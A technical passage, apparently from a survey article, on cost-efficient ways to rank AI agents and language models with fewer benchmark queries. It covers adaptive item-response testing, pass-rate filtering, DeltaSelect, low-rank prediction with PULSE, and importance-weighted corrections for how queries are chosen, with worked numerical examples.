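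*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this loop to results from over 3,000 language models on five question sets. Its system, ATLAS, uses a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum success rate for lucky guesses. It picks at random from the five most informative questions to avoid overusing one type. ATLAS needed 30 to 89 questions per benchmark. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ability estimates from 41 of the 5,600 questions differed from the full-benchmark estimates by 0.157 on average.

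That is precise enough to place a model on a scale from about −3 to 3, but less useful for choosing between models of similar ability. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the estimates would rank two models whose abilities differ by 0.3 in the wrong order about 14% of the time.

Ability is also a slightly different target from the mean score. When queries differ in discrimination, solving a highly discriminating query raises an agent's estimated ability more. Li and colleagues found that 23% to 31% of models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. They see this as an advantage, because ability can separate models with identical accuracy. But an evaluator who wants the agent that solves the most queries could choose a different one by ranking on ability.

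### Measuring an agent and separating two agents

Adaptive testing is designed to measure each agent precisely, but choosing the best agent often takes less precision. Suppose a third agent has an ability of −0.8. With well-matched queries of discrimination 2, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 queries per agent. That many is reasonable for the agents at 1.2 and 0.9, since the gap between them would be about twice its standard error. But the third agent is so far behind the first that with ten queries each, the gap between them would be about 4.5 times its standard error. Giving the third agent another 90 queries would make its ability estimate more precise but would add little to the choice of the best agent.

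The two aims also favor different queries. To separate the agents at 1.2 and −0.8, the best difficulty is halfway between them, at 0.2, where they succeed 88% and 12% of the time. An adaptive test instead gives each agent queries at its own level, so both solve about half. Their raw scores then can't be used to tell which is better, so the comparison depends entirely on the estimated difficulties of the queries they received. When both agents answer the same queries, an error in a query's estimated difficulty affects both of them and largely cancels.

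*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) changes the stopping rule to suit comparisons. Its method also handles scores between 0 and 1, such as a summary's similarity to a reference. The expected score μ follows the same curve as P, and the variance is k × μ × (1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. After rescaling where needed, the method calculates a query's difficulty directly as log((1 − p)/p), where p is the query's average score among past models. It uses one value of k per dataset and metric, and drops queries on which weaker models tend to score higher.

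After a short warm-up, the method ranks the models by estimated ability and calculates a confidence for each pair of neighbors:

confidence = Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SE is a standard error. For abilities of 1.2 and 0.9, the confidence is 86% if both standard errors are 0.2 and 98% if both are 0.1. The method gives more queries only to models in uncertain pairs, prioritizing the model whose next result should reduce the uncertainty most per dollar. It stops when every neighboring pair is resolved or the budget runs out, and reports any unresolved pairs as ties.

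Balkır and colleagues tested this on 21 language models with nine combinations of dataset and metric, covering tasks such as summarization and translation. They repeatedly held out four models, calibrated the queries on the other 17, and ranked the four with a budget of about 20 queries per model, or about 2% of the full evaluation.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Adaptive ranking | 87% |
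| Fixed set of the most discriminating queries | 85% |
| Random queries | 81% |

The percentages are converted from Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, which averaged 0.75, 0.71 and 0.62. Stopping early saved 32% of the queries and 39% of the cost, compared with giving every model as many queries as the most-tested one received. Without early stopping, τ would have been 0.78, so stopping early lowered accuracy only slightly.

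When the method was confident about a pair, it was right 99% of the time. It reached that figure partly by declaring ties for 51% of pairs, although the full data left only 26% unresolved. The confidence also applies to each pair separately, so with five equally good models and a 5% error rate per pair, the chance of at least one false ordering is about 18%.

The published method keeps testing the third and fourth models until it determines their order, even if both are clearly behind the leader. An evaluator who only wants to find the best model could use even fewer queries by ignoring uncertain pairs near the bottom of the ranking.

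*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptive query selection directly on agents. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of one part for the model and one for the scaffold. An evaluator can therefore estimate a new pairing's ability before running it, if the model and scaffold have each appeared in other agents. On SWE-bench Verified, with 30 held-out pairings, this starting estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten random tasks. By about 40 tasks, choosing the most informative tasks had no clear advantage over choosing them at random. These results suggest a benefit for ruling out weak agents early but are less encouraging for separating two finalists, although the experiment measured each agent's ability and didn't test how often the better of two agents would be chosen.

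### Keeping tasks with middling pass rates

Ndzomga proposes a much simpler rule for agents, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved. At either edge of this band, P × (1 − P) is still 84% of its maximum. Every new agent runs on the same reduced set, and the evaluator ranks agents by their average score on it.

Ndzomga tested the rule on eight benchmarks with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on every benchmark except SciCode. It cut GAIA from 165 tasks to 82, which would save about $70 of the median $140 per agent if the kept and removed tasks cost the same on average. Across all the tests, rankings from the reduced sets had an average correlation of 0.91 with rankings from the full benchmarks, compared with 0.82 for random sets of the same size.

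The improvement varied between benchmarks. On CORE-Bench Hard, where the filter kept about 14 of 45 tasks, the correlation was 0.90 with the filter and 0.78 with random tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had the most agents and five attempts per task, the correlation was 0.98 with both. The smaller benchmarks mostly had only one attempt per task and far fewer agents, so the filter may help most where a random subset would be very noisy.

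A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the reduced set ranks the best agent first. The correlation covers the whole leaderboard, including many pairs that are easy to order, and some of the agreement is automatic because the kept tasks also count towards the full score. When Ndzomga held out all the agents with a particular scaffold, even the best selection method for each benchmark put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order. Such errors are most likely between agents with similar scores, which may include the top two.

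Pass rates estimated from a few agents are also imprecise. If five past agents each have a 50% chance of solving a task, the filter drops this ideal task 37.5% of the time, because only two or three successes fall within the band. With ten agents, it drops the task only 11% of the time, but it keeps about a third of the tasks whose true pass rate is 80%. Ndzomga considers five to ten agents enough to start and about fifteen necessary for stable results.

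### DeltaSelect

A developer who changes an agent's instructions may want to compare the old and new versions several times a week. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) builds a small fixed set of tasks for this purpose. Its data come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks. Most of the 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort have four recorded runs per task.

For each task, DeltaSelect picks one of each configuration's four runs at random and correlates these results with the configurations' full-benchmark scores. It repeats this 10,000 times and ranks the task by the fifth percentile of the correlations, so a task ranks highly only if a single run is nearly always informative. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a fifth percentile of at least 0.50. DeltaSelect then works down the list, adding each task that still fits the budget.

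The score for each run is the fraction of newly required software tests that the agent's patch passes. This partial credit keeps information that a pass-or-fail score would discard. With pass-or-fail scores, only 11 tasks would have reached a correlation of 0.50. A separate straight-line fit for each task converts its fraction into an estimated full-benchmark score, and tasks with smaller fitting errors get more weight.

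Conn calculates that running nine tasks once each could distinguish Claude Opus 5 at medium effort from Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort for $113, compared with $3,064 for the benchmark's published runs of the two. But running nearly all the tasks once would cost $741, so dropping the repeats cuts the cost about fourfold, and using fewer tasks cuts it a further 6.5-fold.

This example is also easy, since the full benchmark had already shown a gap of 20.3 points. The projected p-value is 0.047, so a real one-run test would reach significance only about half the time. Conn used the same data to choose the tasks and calculate the result, and didn't compare the selected tasks with random ones at equal cost.

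The set was more useful for reducing an agent's cost. Conn revised a coding agent's instructions over 13 evaluations on eight tasks, spending $27.86 in total. The cost of one evaluation fell from $4.18 to $1.75, with a saving on every task. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.33), and repeating three of the configurations unchanged moved their scores by up to 4.3 points.

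### When there are no past results

A new benchmark has no past results, and producing them can take more computation than they later save. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models at four temperature settings on every query, the equivalent of 68 full evaluations. They estimate that the savings make up for this after about 70 further evaluations. An evaluator with ten candidates and no public results would use less computation by running all ten on every query. Using fewer calibration models would reduce the initial computation, but the experiments didn't establish how few would be enough.

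Ge and colleagues instead predict difficulty from the task description, code repository, tests and reference solution. They measure how often their model assigns a higher chance of success to an attempt that succeeded than to one that failed, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. For new tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 84%, compared with 72% for predictions that used only each agent's average and 94% for those that used difficulties fitted to real results. For SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark new to the predictor, it was about 70%, compared with 57% using agent averages and 91% using fitted difficulties. An evaluator could use such predictions to make a rough first selection of queries, then revise it as results arrive.

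### When a candidate is much stronger than past agents

The 30–70% filter can select the wrong tasks when all the candidates are strong, because it uses the pass rates of past agents. If we treat past agents as one agent of ability 0 in a Rasch model with a discrimination of 1, the filter keeps tasks with difficulties from about −0.85 to 0.85. A new agent with an ability of 2 would solve 76% to 95% of these tasks, and a close rival would have nearly the same results. The best tasks for separating the two have a difficulty near 2, but the filter drops them because only about 12% of past agents solved them. Counting only the strongest past agents would shift the band toward harder tasks, but using fewer agents would make the pass rates less certain.

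Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, studied this problem for methods that estimate a model's full score from at most 50 questions. When new and old models came from the same group, a regression on randomly chosen questions had an average error 37% lower than the plain average of a random sample. When the new models were stronger than all the old ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat that plain average. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), removing strong reference models similarly damaged predictions much more than removing weak ones.

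These studies measured errors in predicted scores, but errors that affect all candidates alike can leave their ranking unchanged. Ndzomga found that rankings held up much better than predicted scores when the scaffold changed. However, the selected tasks may still not reliably rank two finalists that solve nearly all of them. After a large jump in ability, Ndzomga recommends running the full set of tasks and possibly making a new selection.

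The relationship between difficulty and success can change too. *CurveShift* (2026) compares the LiveCodeBench results of language models from before and after reasoning models arrived. It finds a real shift on hard problems after controlling for ability on easy and medium ones, though the shift is smaller than a naive comparison suggests. Difficulties estimated from older models can therefore be slightly wrong for newer ones.

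### When the scaffold changes

Conn ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the same eight tasks in OpenAI's Codex and compared the results with the published runs, which used a simpler scaffold. At low reasoning effort, the estimated score was −0.5% based on the published runs and 20.4% based on the Codex runs. (The straight-line conversion can produce negative scores.) At medium effort, the estimates were 19.4% and 45.5%. Across three effort levels, Codex cost 1.5 to 3.5 times as much. Each Codex score came from one run per task, so chance accounts for some of the gap, but the published numbers were clearly a poor basis for planning.

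A stronger scaffold or model can also leave a task set with no room for improvement. In an earlier trial at high effort, five of six tasks scored 96.7% to 100% and the sixth scored zero. Conn therefore requires a baseline run in the developer's own scaffold before any comparison. If nearly all the tasks score close to 0% or 100%, the developer needs a different set.

### When a faulty query looks informative

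If a question has a wrong official answer that weaker agents tend to choose, 80% of weak agents and 20% of strong ones might be marked correct. Its overall pass rate could then be 50%, within the 30–70% filter. Fisher information doesn't expose this fault, because the formula squares the discrimination, so a value of −2 looks as informative as 2. Balkır and colleagues therefore remove queries with a negative relationship to ability, and Li and colleagues also require a minimum positive correlation.

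*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looks for flawed questions by adding a ceiling, the highest success rate that any model could reach. It fits each question's results twice, once with a ceiling of 100% and once with a ceiling of zero. If the second fit is better, stronger models are increasingly rejecting the official answer. The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Strong AI models judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or to have no clear answer, but these judges could share the tested models' mistakes.

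Faulty queries can also favor a particular candidate. Land and Bikel found that one model, trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the questions or tuned too closely to the benchmark.

For coding tasks, a high estimated difficulty may mean that the tests are unreasonably strict or that the task is impossible. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that fitted difficulties reflect both problems. Conn cites OpenAI's estimate that roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. One broken task has little effect on an average over 113 tasks but could decide a comparison based on nine, though nine tasks are few enough to check by hand.

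### Fixed sets or adaptive queries

Ndzomga's filter and DeltaSelect choose all their queries before the evaluation starts. Every agent then runs on the same set, which keeps the advantage of paired comparisons, and all the runs can happen at once. Adaptive testing has to wait for each result and usually gives different agents different queries, but it can move to harder queries when an agent is stronger than expected.

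Balkır and colleagues compared the fixed set of discriminating queries with the adaptive method on model families not used in calibration. On five of nine combinations of dataset and metric, the fixed set ranked the three new models perfectly every time. On two others, both based on TruthfulQA, it ranked them in roughly reverse order, with no sign that the ranking was wrong. Across all nine combinations, the fixed set ranked about 82% of pairs correctly and the adaptive method 88%.

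A fixed set also becomes less trustworthy the more often a developer uses it. After nine rounds of changes, Conn's agent may have become better at those eight tasks without improving on others. A final comparison on fresh queries would show whether the improvement extends to other tasks.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by choosing shared queries in batches. All candidates could start with 30 random queries, which would give rough estimates of their abilities and show whether the old difficulties still fit. The remaining agents would then run on a second batch with difficulties near the leaders' estimated abilities, and the evaluator could repeat this after each elimination. This keeps the comparisons paired and adjusts to strong candidates without waiting for each result. Including some random queries in each batch would guard against a selection that happens to favor one agent's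 specialty. The average score on the chosen queries still wouldn't estimate the score on the whole pool.

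## Predicting the results of runs that were not made

A fitted difficulty model estimates each agent's chance of success on every query, including queries the agent has never run. If the estimate is 57%, an evaluator could write 0.57 in the empty cell of the score matrix. With good enough predictions, running a tenth of the cells might be almost as informative as running all of them.

Prediction can work because results are correlated across agents and queries. Two agents that have solved the same queries so far will probably get the same result on the next one, and an agent will probably fail a query that most other agents failed.

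### Low-rank factorization

The simplest way to use these correlations gives each agent one number, u, and each query one number, v, and predicts the score as u × v. A table that fits this rule exactly has rank 1. Suppose that each score is the fraction of software tests that an agent's patch passes, and that the evaluator has made six of twelve possible runs. The cells in italics are predictions:

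| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Agent B | 0.72 | *0.48* | *0.32* | *0.16* | 0.42 |
| Agent C | 0.45 | *0.30* | *0.20* | *0.10* | 0.26 |

In an exact rank-1 table of scores, if agent B scored 0.8 times as much as agent A on query 1, each of B's missing scores is 0.8 times A's score on the same query. Zhou and colleagues point out that m + n − 1 cells are enough to recover such a table for m agents and n queries. For ten agents and 500 queries, that would be 509 runs instead of 5,000.

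Real results are much noisier. Suppose the numbers in the table are chances of success, and agent B's only run, on query 1, succeeds. The evaluator then records 1 instead of 0.72, the rule scales up B's whole row, and B's average becomes 0.58, ahead of A. If the run fails, B's whole row becomes zero. The evaluator therefore needs many runs per agent and has to fit the u's and v's by least squares. One common method finds the best u's with the v's fixed, then the best v's with the u's fixed, and repeats until the values barely change.

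A rank-1 table with positive numbers puts the agents in the same order on every query, so it can't describe one agent that is better at databases and another that is better at web pages. A rank-2 table can, because it gives each agent and each query two numbers, multiplies them in pairs and adds the products. The two-parameter difficulty model is a rank-2 table passed through an S-shaped curve, since a × (θ − b) equals θ × a + 1 × (−ab). Tables of higher rank can describe more patterns but need more runs to fit.

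### UCB-E-LRF

The second algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, UCB-E-LRF, brought low-rank factorization to the problem of choosing the best language model or prompt. It works as follows:

1. Run a random 5% of all the agent-query pairs.
2. Fit 64 rank-1 factorizations, each with some of the results left out at random. Their average is the prediction for an empty cell, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty.
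3. Average each agent's known and predicted scores, and add a bonus for uncertainty. Choose the agent with the highest total.
4. Run that agent on the 32 untried queries with the most uncertain predictions, refit the factorizations, and return to step 3.

When the budget runs out, the algorithm picks the agent with the highest average of known and predicted scores.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on six recorded tables, each with 103 to 205 models, prompts or settings. They report that 5% to 15% of the usual evaluations were enough to find the best candidate, although the hardest table took more than 20% before every trial succeeded. They counted near-ties as correct, such as any candidate within one percentage point of the best.

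Predictions account for only part of this saving. On one version of AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, UCB-E-LRF and plain UCB-E both succeeded in every trial after evaluating 8% of the table, while the non-adaptive methods needed 80% to 90%. Plain UCB-E makes no predictions, so nearly all of the saving on this test came from adaptive allocation.

Predictions helped most when the candidates were different prompts for the same model and had nearly equal scores. On these tables, UCB-E-LRF had to evaluate about 10 percentage points less of the table than UCB-E. On easier tables, it had to evaluate 2 to 3 points more. Choosing queries with uncertain predictions seems to have been essential, since on the hard table where Zhou and colleagues tested a version that used the predictions but drew queries at random, it did clearly worse.

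The results were worse for agents. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, compared the two algorithms on four tasks, including two pipelines in which a separate model fills each of two roles. With nine models to choose from, each pipeline has 81 possible combinations. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen candidate over 50 repetitions, with a budget of 20% of the full table:

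| Task | Candidates | Best candidate | Chosen by UCB-E | Chosen by UCB-E-LRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 9 | 74.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% |
| BFCL, using software tools | 9 | 70.0% | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several facts | 81 | 74.3% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| MathQA, mathematics | 81 | 98.8% | 98.4% | 91.9% |

A larger budget didn't reliably help. On HotpotQA, the pipeline that UCB-E-LRF chose averaged 67.8% with a tenth of the table and only 59.8% with three tenths. Hua and colleagues blame the rigid rank-1 rule, and the pipelines' behavior makes this plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model, but as a planner it often answered from memory without calling the second model, which had the search tools. A pipeline that answers from memory probably solves different questions from one that searches, and the rule's single number per pipeline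 can't represent that difference.

### PULSE

Tolochinsky and colleagues keep the predictions but correct them with real results. Their method, PULSE, chooses agents adaptively with the UCB-E index but draws each agent's queries at random. It predicts that agent i will solve query j with probability

Ŝᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−uᵢ · vⱼ))

where uᵢ and vⱼ are now lists of 100 numbers each, and the dot means multiplying them pair by pair and adding up the products. The fit makes the known successes and failures as likely as possible, with a penalty on large numbers to prevent overfitting.

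PULSE could not learn so many numbers from a few runs, so it learns the query numbers from a training matrix, a table of older models' results on the same queries. It then freezes those numbers and updates only the current candidates' numbers during the evaluation.

Each time PULSE runs an agent on a new query, it estimates the agent's mean score over the whole pool. Let k be the number of queries the agent had not yet tried, S the new result, Ŝ its prediction, and λ a weight between 0 and 1:

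estimate = (1/n) × [known scores + λ × (sum of the k predictions) + k × (S − λ × Ŝ)]

The last term is the correction. Each untried query had a 1/k chance of being drawn, so the formula multiplies the error on the drawn query by k to estimate the total error on all the untried queries.

For example, suppose an agent has run four of ten queries and solved three. PULSE gives it a 90% chance on four of the remaining six queries and a 15% chance on the other two. In fact, it would solve three of the four and neither of the two, so its true mean is 0.60. Adding the predictions to the known scores without any correction gives 0.69. The table shows the estimate after one more run:

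| Query drawn | Number of such queries | Estimate without predictions (λ = 0) | Corrected estimate (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance, solved | 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 90% chance, failed | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 15% chance, failed | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average over all six | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both estimates average exactly 0.60. This holds for any predictions because the average correction replaces the sum of the predictions with the sum of the true scores. The proof requires only that PULSE fixes the predictions and the weight before the new result arrives, and that each query's chance of being drawn is known. Here the predictions also halve the variance, from 0.09 to 0.045. PULSE averages these estimates over all the times it has selected the agent. In practice it runs 64 queries at a time and scales the correction to match.

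### How much weight to give the predictions

The best weight is the covariance between the predictions and the true results on the untried queries, divided by the variance of the predictions. With that weight, the variance of each estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true results. In the example, ρ² is 0.5. If the number of runs needed is proportional to the variance, a correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the runs, 0.5 saves 25% and 0.7 saves 49%.

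The evaluator can't calculate the best weight without knowing the missing results. PULSE starts with a weight of zero and then sets it from the average of the agent's past corrections. An average near zero gives a weight near 1. This rule can therefore give a high weight to predictions that are right on average but don't help identify which queries the agent will solve, and those predictions would increase the variance.

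This has happened with prediction-powered inference, an earlier method that PULSE builds on. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports that, in an analysis of deforestation data with a deliberately poor predictor, the method needed 40 data points to detect an effect that the ordinary method detected with 35.

### The confidence interval

Ordinary formulas for confidence intervals assume independent samples. PULSE never repeats a query and keeps changing its predictions, so its estimates aren't independent. Tolochinsky and colleagues instead use an inequality for sequences in which each error averages zero given everything that came before. After K single-query steps, the chance of an error of at least ε is at most

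2 × exp(−K × ε² / (2w + 4ε/3))

where w is an upper limit on the average variance of the single-step estimates.

For an agent that solves 60% of queries, w is about 0.24 without predictions, and the formula gives about 807 queries for a 95% interval of plus or minus five points. If predictions halve w, the number of queries falls to about 453. The reduction is 44% rather than 50% because the second term in the denominator stays the same.

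To use this interval, an evaluator must assume a value for w, which depends on results nobody has seen. PULSE itself doesn't need this value because it chooses agents with the standard UCB-E bonus, √(a/R). The predictions therefore improve each agent's average without reducing the bonus.

### Results on 2,200 models

Tolochinsky and colleagues used recorded results of about 4,400 language models on six benchmarks with 21,500 questions in total. The older half of the models formed the training matrix, and the newer half, about 2,200, were the candidates. One test pool was MMLU-Pro, with 12,000 questions, and the other combined the remaining five benchmarks. The researchers also built smaller candidate sets of 1,000 models in which the best model led by about one, two or three points.

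PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E to pick the best model 95% of the time. It was more accurate than UCB-E at every budget and added only about a minute of computing to each evaluation.

A version that used the same predictions without the correction did worst throughout, behind even UCB-E. The budget of 540,800 runs averages about 246 per model, or 2% of the questions in MMLU-Pro. Predictions therefore made up about 98% of an average model's uncorrected score, and any systematic error in them carried over into the ranking almost in full.

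As with difficulty estimates, the saving depends on having past results. For MMLU-Pro, the training matrix holds about 26 million, almost 50 times the evaluation budget.

### When predictions save little

Randomness in the agents limits how good any prediction can be. In Miller's example of evenly spread success rates, only a third of the variance in single results comes from differences between queries. Even a model that predicted every success rate exactly would have a ρ² of one third, so using it could save at most a third of the runs.

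Predictions also become less useful as an agent works through the pool, since fewer results are missing. PULSE can do worse than the plain average at that point, because it gives its rough early estimates the same weight as its later ones. If an agent tries all 50 queries in a small benchmark, one at a time, and solves 60% of them, the plain average is its exact mean on the pool. PULSE's average would still have a standard error of about four points if the predictions had no weight. The evaluator can avoid this by using the plain average for any agent that has run every query.

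If the queries are only a sample of future work, as with the company's bugs, predicting results for the rest of the pool can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the pool's limited size. PULSE's interval covers only an agent's mean score on that pool.

### Systems unlike those seen before

All these methods assume that the queries that were hard for earlier systems will also be hard for new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods, using 50 queries to predict full scores on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one version of the test, they divided the models into old and new at random. In the other, they treated the weakest half as old and the strongest 30% as new.

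| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random queries | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on 50 random queries | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank prediction | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Predictions with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For stronger models, low-rank prediction had about three times the error of the plain average. These errors don't necessarily cancel when an evaluator compares candidates. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the regression became less accurate the further the new models were above the range of the old ones, so it was least reliable for the strongest candidates.

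The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses the same kind of correction as PULSE but a different predictor. Its results are the best available evidence of how PULSE would handle much stronger agents. With stronger models, it still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, so the correction prevents the large errors of the uncorrected methods.

However, the correction can't restore the lost savings. The method's error was 30% lower than the plain average's for similar models but only 13% lower for stronger ones. With 200 queries, the reduction in error for stronger models fell to 2%. PULSE's own experiment tested newer models, but many of these may have been no stronger than the old ones, so it was probably an easier test.

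Running more random queries is a serious alternative to predicting results. For similar models, the plain average of 100 random queries had an error of 3.3 points, the same as the corrected method with 50. For stronger models, the plain average was better, at 3.1 points against 4.0. The regression with 50 queries had an error of only 2.9 points for similar models, so the averages Zhang and colleagues report don't quite support their claim that random sampling with twice the data beats every method.

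### Random samples on agent benchmarks

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 70 benchmarks, ten of them for agents. Each method chose a small subset of queries to estimate the full score. On the agent benchmarks, a random tenth of the queries gave an average error of 5.5 points. Two methods with more elaborate selection, ZipBench and TinyBenchmarks, had errors of 5.5 and 6.0 points.

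Random subsets usually work well but occasionally produce large errors. Because models tend to fail on the same queries, a subset that happens to be easy raises nearly all their scores. Ling and colleagues' BestRand method reduces this risk by drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few test models score closest to their averages on a larger pool. On the same agent benchmarks, this lowered the error from 5.5 to 4.8 points.

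An evaluator who only wants the best agent has less need for this, because running all the candidates on the same subset cancels the error they share. Sharing queries may also capture much of what PULSE gains from predictions. Kotawala's median factor of 2.15 means 53% fewer queries, compared with PULSE's best saving of 46%, and sharing queries requires no past results. The two figures come from different tests. Both savings come largely from removing the effect of query difficulty, so combining the methods would probably save less than the figures suggest.

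For ten new agents and 200 private queries, testing every agent on the same random list of queries is safer than predicting results. Predictions make more sense when there are thousands of queries and a table of results from similar systems is already available. Even then, the evaluator should correct the predictions using results on randomly drawn queries, or reweight the results if the queries were chosen deliberately.

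## Correcting for the way the queries were chosen

An agent's average score on deliberately chosen queries can differ greatly from its average on the work it will do. As Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Active Testing* (2021), testing a model on the queries it is least certain about will probably overstate its error rate, because those queries tend to be harder than average. The overstatement is larger for overconfident models, so it can also distort a comparison between two models.

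### When the choice of queries changes the winner

For example, in a pool of 100 queries, agents A and B both solve 50 and both fail 26. A alone solves 10 and B alone solves 14, so A scores 60% and B scores 64%. As before, skipping any of the 76 queries on which they get the same result leaves B four queries ahead.

Uneven selection among the other 24 queries can reverse the result. If a rule picks 8 of the 10 queries that only A solves and 4 of the 14 that only B solves, A wins by 8 to 4, even though B solves more of the 24.

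This could easily happen by accident. An evaluator might choose hard queries by picking the ones that a small model from the same family as B fails. B probably fails many of them too, so the sample contains too few of the queries that only B solves. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) similarly reports that test sets filtered to be hard for one model could be unfairly hard for other models built from the same pretrained model.

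If the evaluator knows each query's chance of selection, importance weighting can correct the count by dividing each result by that chance. Here each query that only A solves had a 0.8 chance of selection, and each query that only B solves had a 4/14 chance. The corrected totals are 8/0.8 = 10 for A and 4/(4/14) = 14 for B, which puts B ahead again. A query with a 4/14 chance of selection counts 3.5 times when it appears, so it counts once on average.

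The totals come out exactly right here because the sample contains exactly the expected number of each kind. Usually it won't. Suppose the rule includes each of the 24 queries independently with the chances above, which gives 12 queries on average:

| Sampling and counting | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| Uneven chances, plain count | 4% |
| Uneven chances, weighted count | 74% |
| Equal chances of one half, plain count | 79% |

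Weighting removes the bias, but the estimated gap has 56% more variance than it would if every query had an equal chance of being chosen. This is because a few heavily weighted wins for B represent all 14.

### Three or more agents

With more agents, an evaluator can safely skip a query only if all the remaining candidates score the same on it. Suppose a third agent, C, solves 70 of the 100 queries, and a rule selects the queries on which A and B disagree:

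| Queries | Number | Solved by A | Solved by B | Solved by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B get different results | 24 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| A and B get the same result | 76 | 50 | 50 | 59 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 64 | 70 |

B looks best on the selected queries, although C is six points better overall. C's advantage comes entirely from queries that A and B both fail, which the rule never selects. An adaptive method that focuses on its two early leaders can make this mistake with any agent that starts badly.

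A random sample of the skipped queries largely fixes the problem. Suppose the evaluator runs all three agents on the 24 queries and on 19 of the other 76, chosen at random. Each of the 19 had a one-in-four chance of selection, so it counts four times. With these weights, the 43 queries put C ahead about 94% of the time, compared with 28% without them. The same weights work for every pair of agents, as long as all the agents run on every selected query.

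### Weights for adaptive selection

An adaptive rule changes the selection chances after each result and never picks the same query twice. Simply dividing each result by the chance it had at its own draw then gives a biased estimate, because the queries already used can no longer come up. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solve this with the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. If the evaluator uses K of the n queries, the query drawn at step t gets the weight

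weight = 1 + (n − K)/(n − t) × (1/((n − t + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the chance the rule gave that query at that step. The estimate is the average of the weighted results. There are n − t + 1 queries left at step t, so (n − t + 1) × q compares the query's chance with what it would have been in a uniform draw.

Suppose an evaluator will use 20 of 100 queries. On the first draw, a query with a 3% chance of selection gets a weight of 0.46, and one with a 0.2% chance gets a weight of 4.2. Every weight is 1 if sampling is uniform or if the evaluator uses the whole pool. PULSE's correction needs no such weights because PULSE draws each agent's queries uniformly.

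To compare two agents, the evaluator can apply LURE to the difference between their scores on each query. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for each step considered on its own, the variance is lowest when each query's chance of being selected is proportional to the size of the value being averaged. For two agents that either succeed or fail, that value is 1 or −1 on discordant queries, where only one agent succeeds, and 0 on all others. The ideal rule would therefore sample only discordant queries, each with the same probability.

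In practice, a selection rule has to predict which queries are discordant, and some mistakes do more harm than others. A query with a low chance of selection gets a large weight if it is drawn. That weight has no effect if the agents agree on the query, because it multiplies a difference of zero, but if they disagree, the query can dominate the estimate. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that badly calibrated weights from early draws stay in the estimate and can greatly increase its variance, even if the rule improves later.

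Mixing in random queries limits this risk. With probability ε the evaluator draws uniformly from the remaining queries, and otherwise follows the rule. No LURE weight can then exceed 1/ε, so drawing a tenth of the queries at random keeps every weight at 10 or below. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove a variance bound that doubles when the smallest selection probability is halved. The drawback of random draws is that they spend some of the budget on queries that are uninformative according to the rule.

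### Why weighting can't correct a deterministic rule

A deterministic rule always takes the query it rates highest, so it selects that query with probability 1 and every other query with probability 0. No weight can make the selected queries represent the ones that had no chance of selection. In the example with 24 discordant queries, the evaluator would know that the rule had picked 8 wins for A and 4 for B, but not that these were 8 of 10 and 4 of 14. Select-LLM chooses queries this way and compares plain averages, so the evidence for it comes from replays, not from a guarantee that its estimates are unbiased.

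Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to make such a rule random. The evaluator can use a softmax function to turn the rule's ratings into selection probabilities, or follow the rule most of the time and, with a small probability, pick a query uniformly at random instead.

The second option is formally unbiased, but it can leave most of the selected queries with little effect on the estimate. If an evaluator selects 20 of 100 queries and makes one in ten selections at random, the rule picks about 18 queries and about two are random. The LURE weights are at most about 0.2 for the queries picked by the rule and between 8 and 10 for the random ones, so the two random queries carry roughly nine tenths of the total weight. Graded probabilities usually spread the weight more evenly.

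### Sampling within groups, and a fresh sample for the finalists

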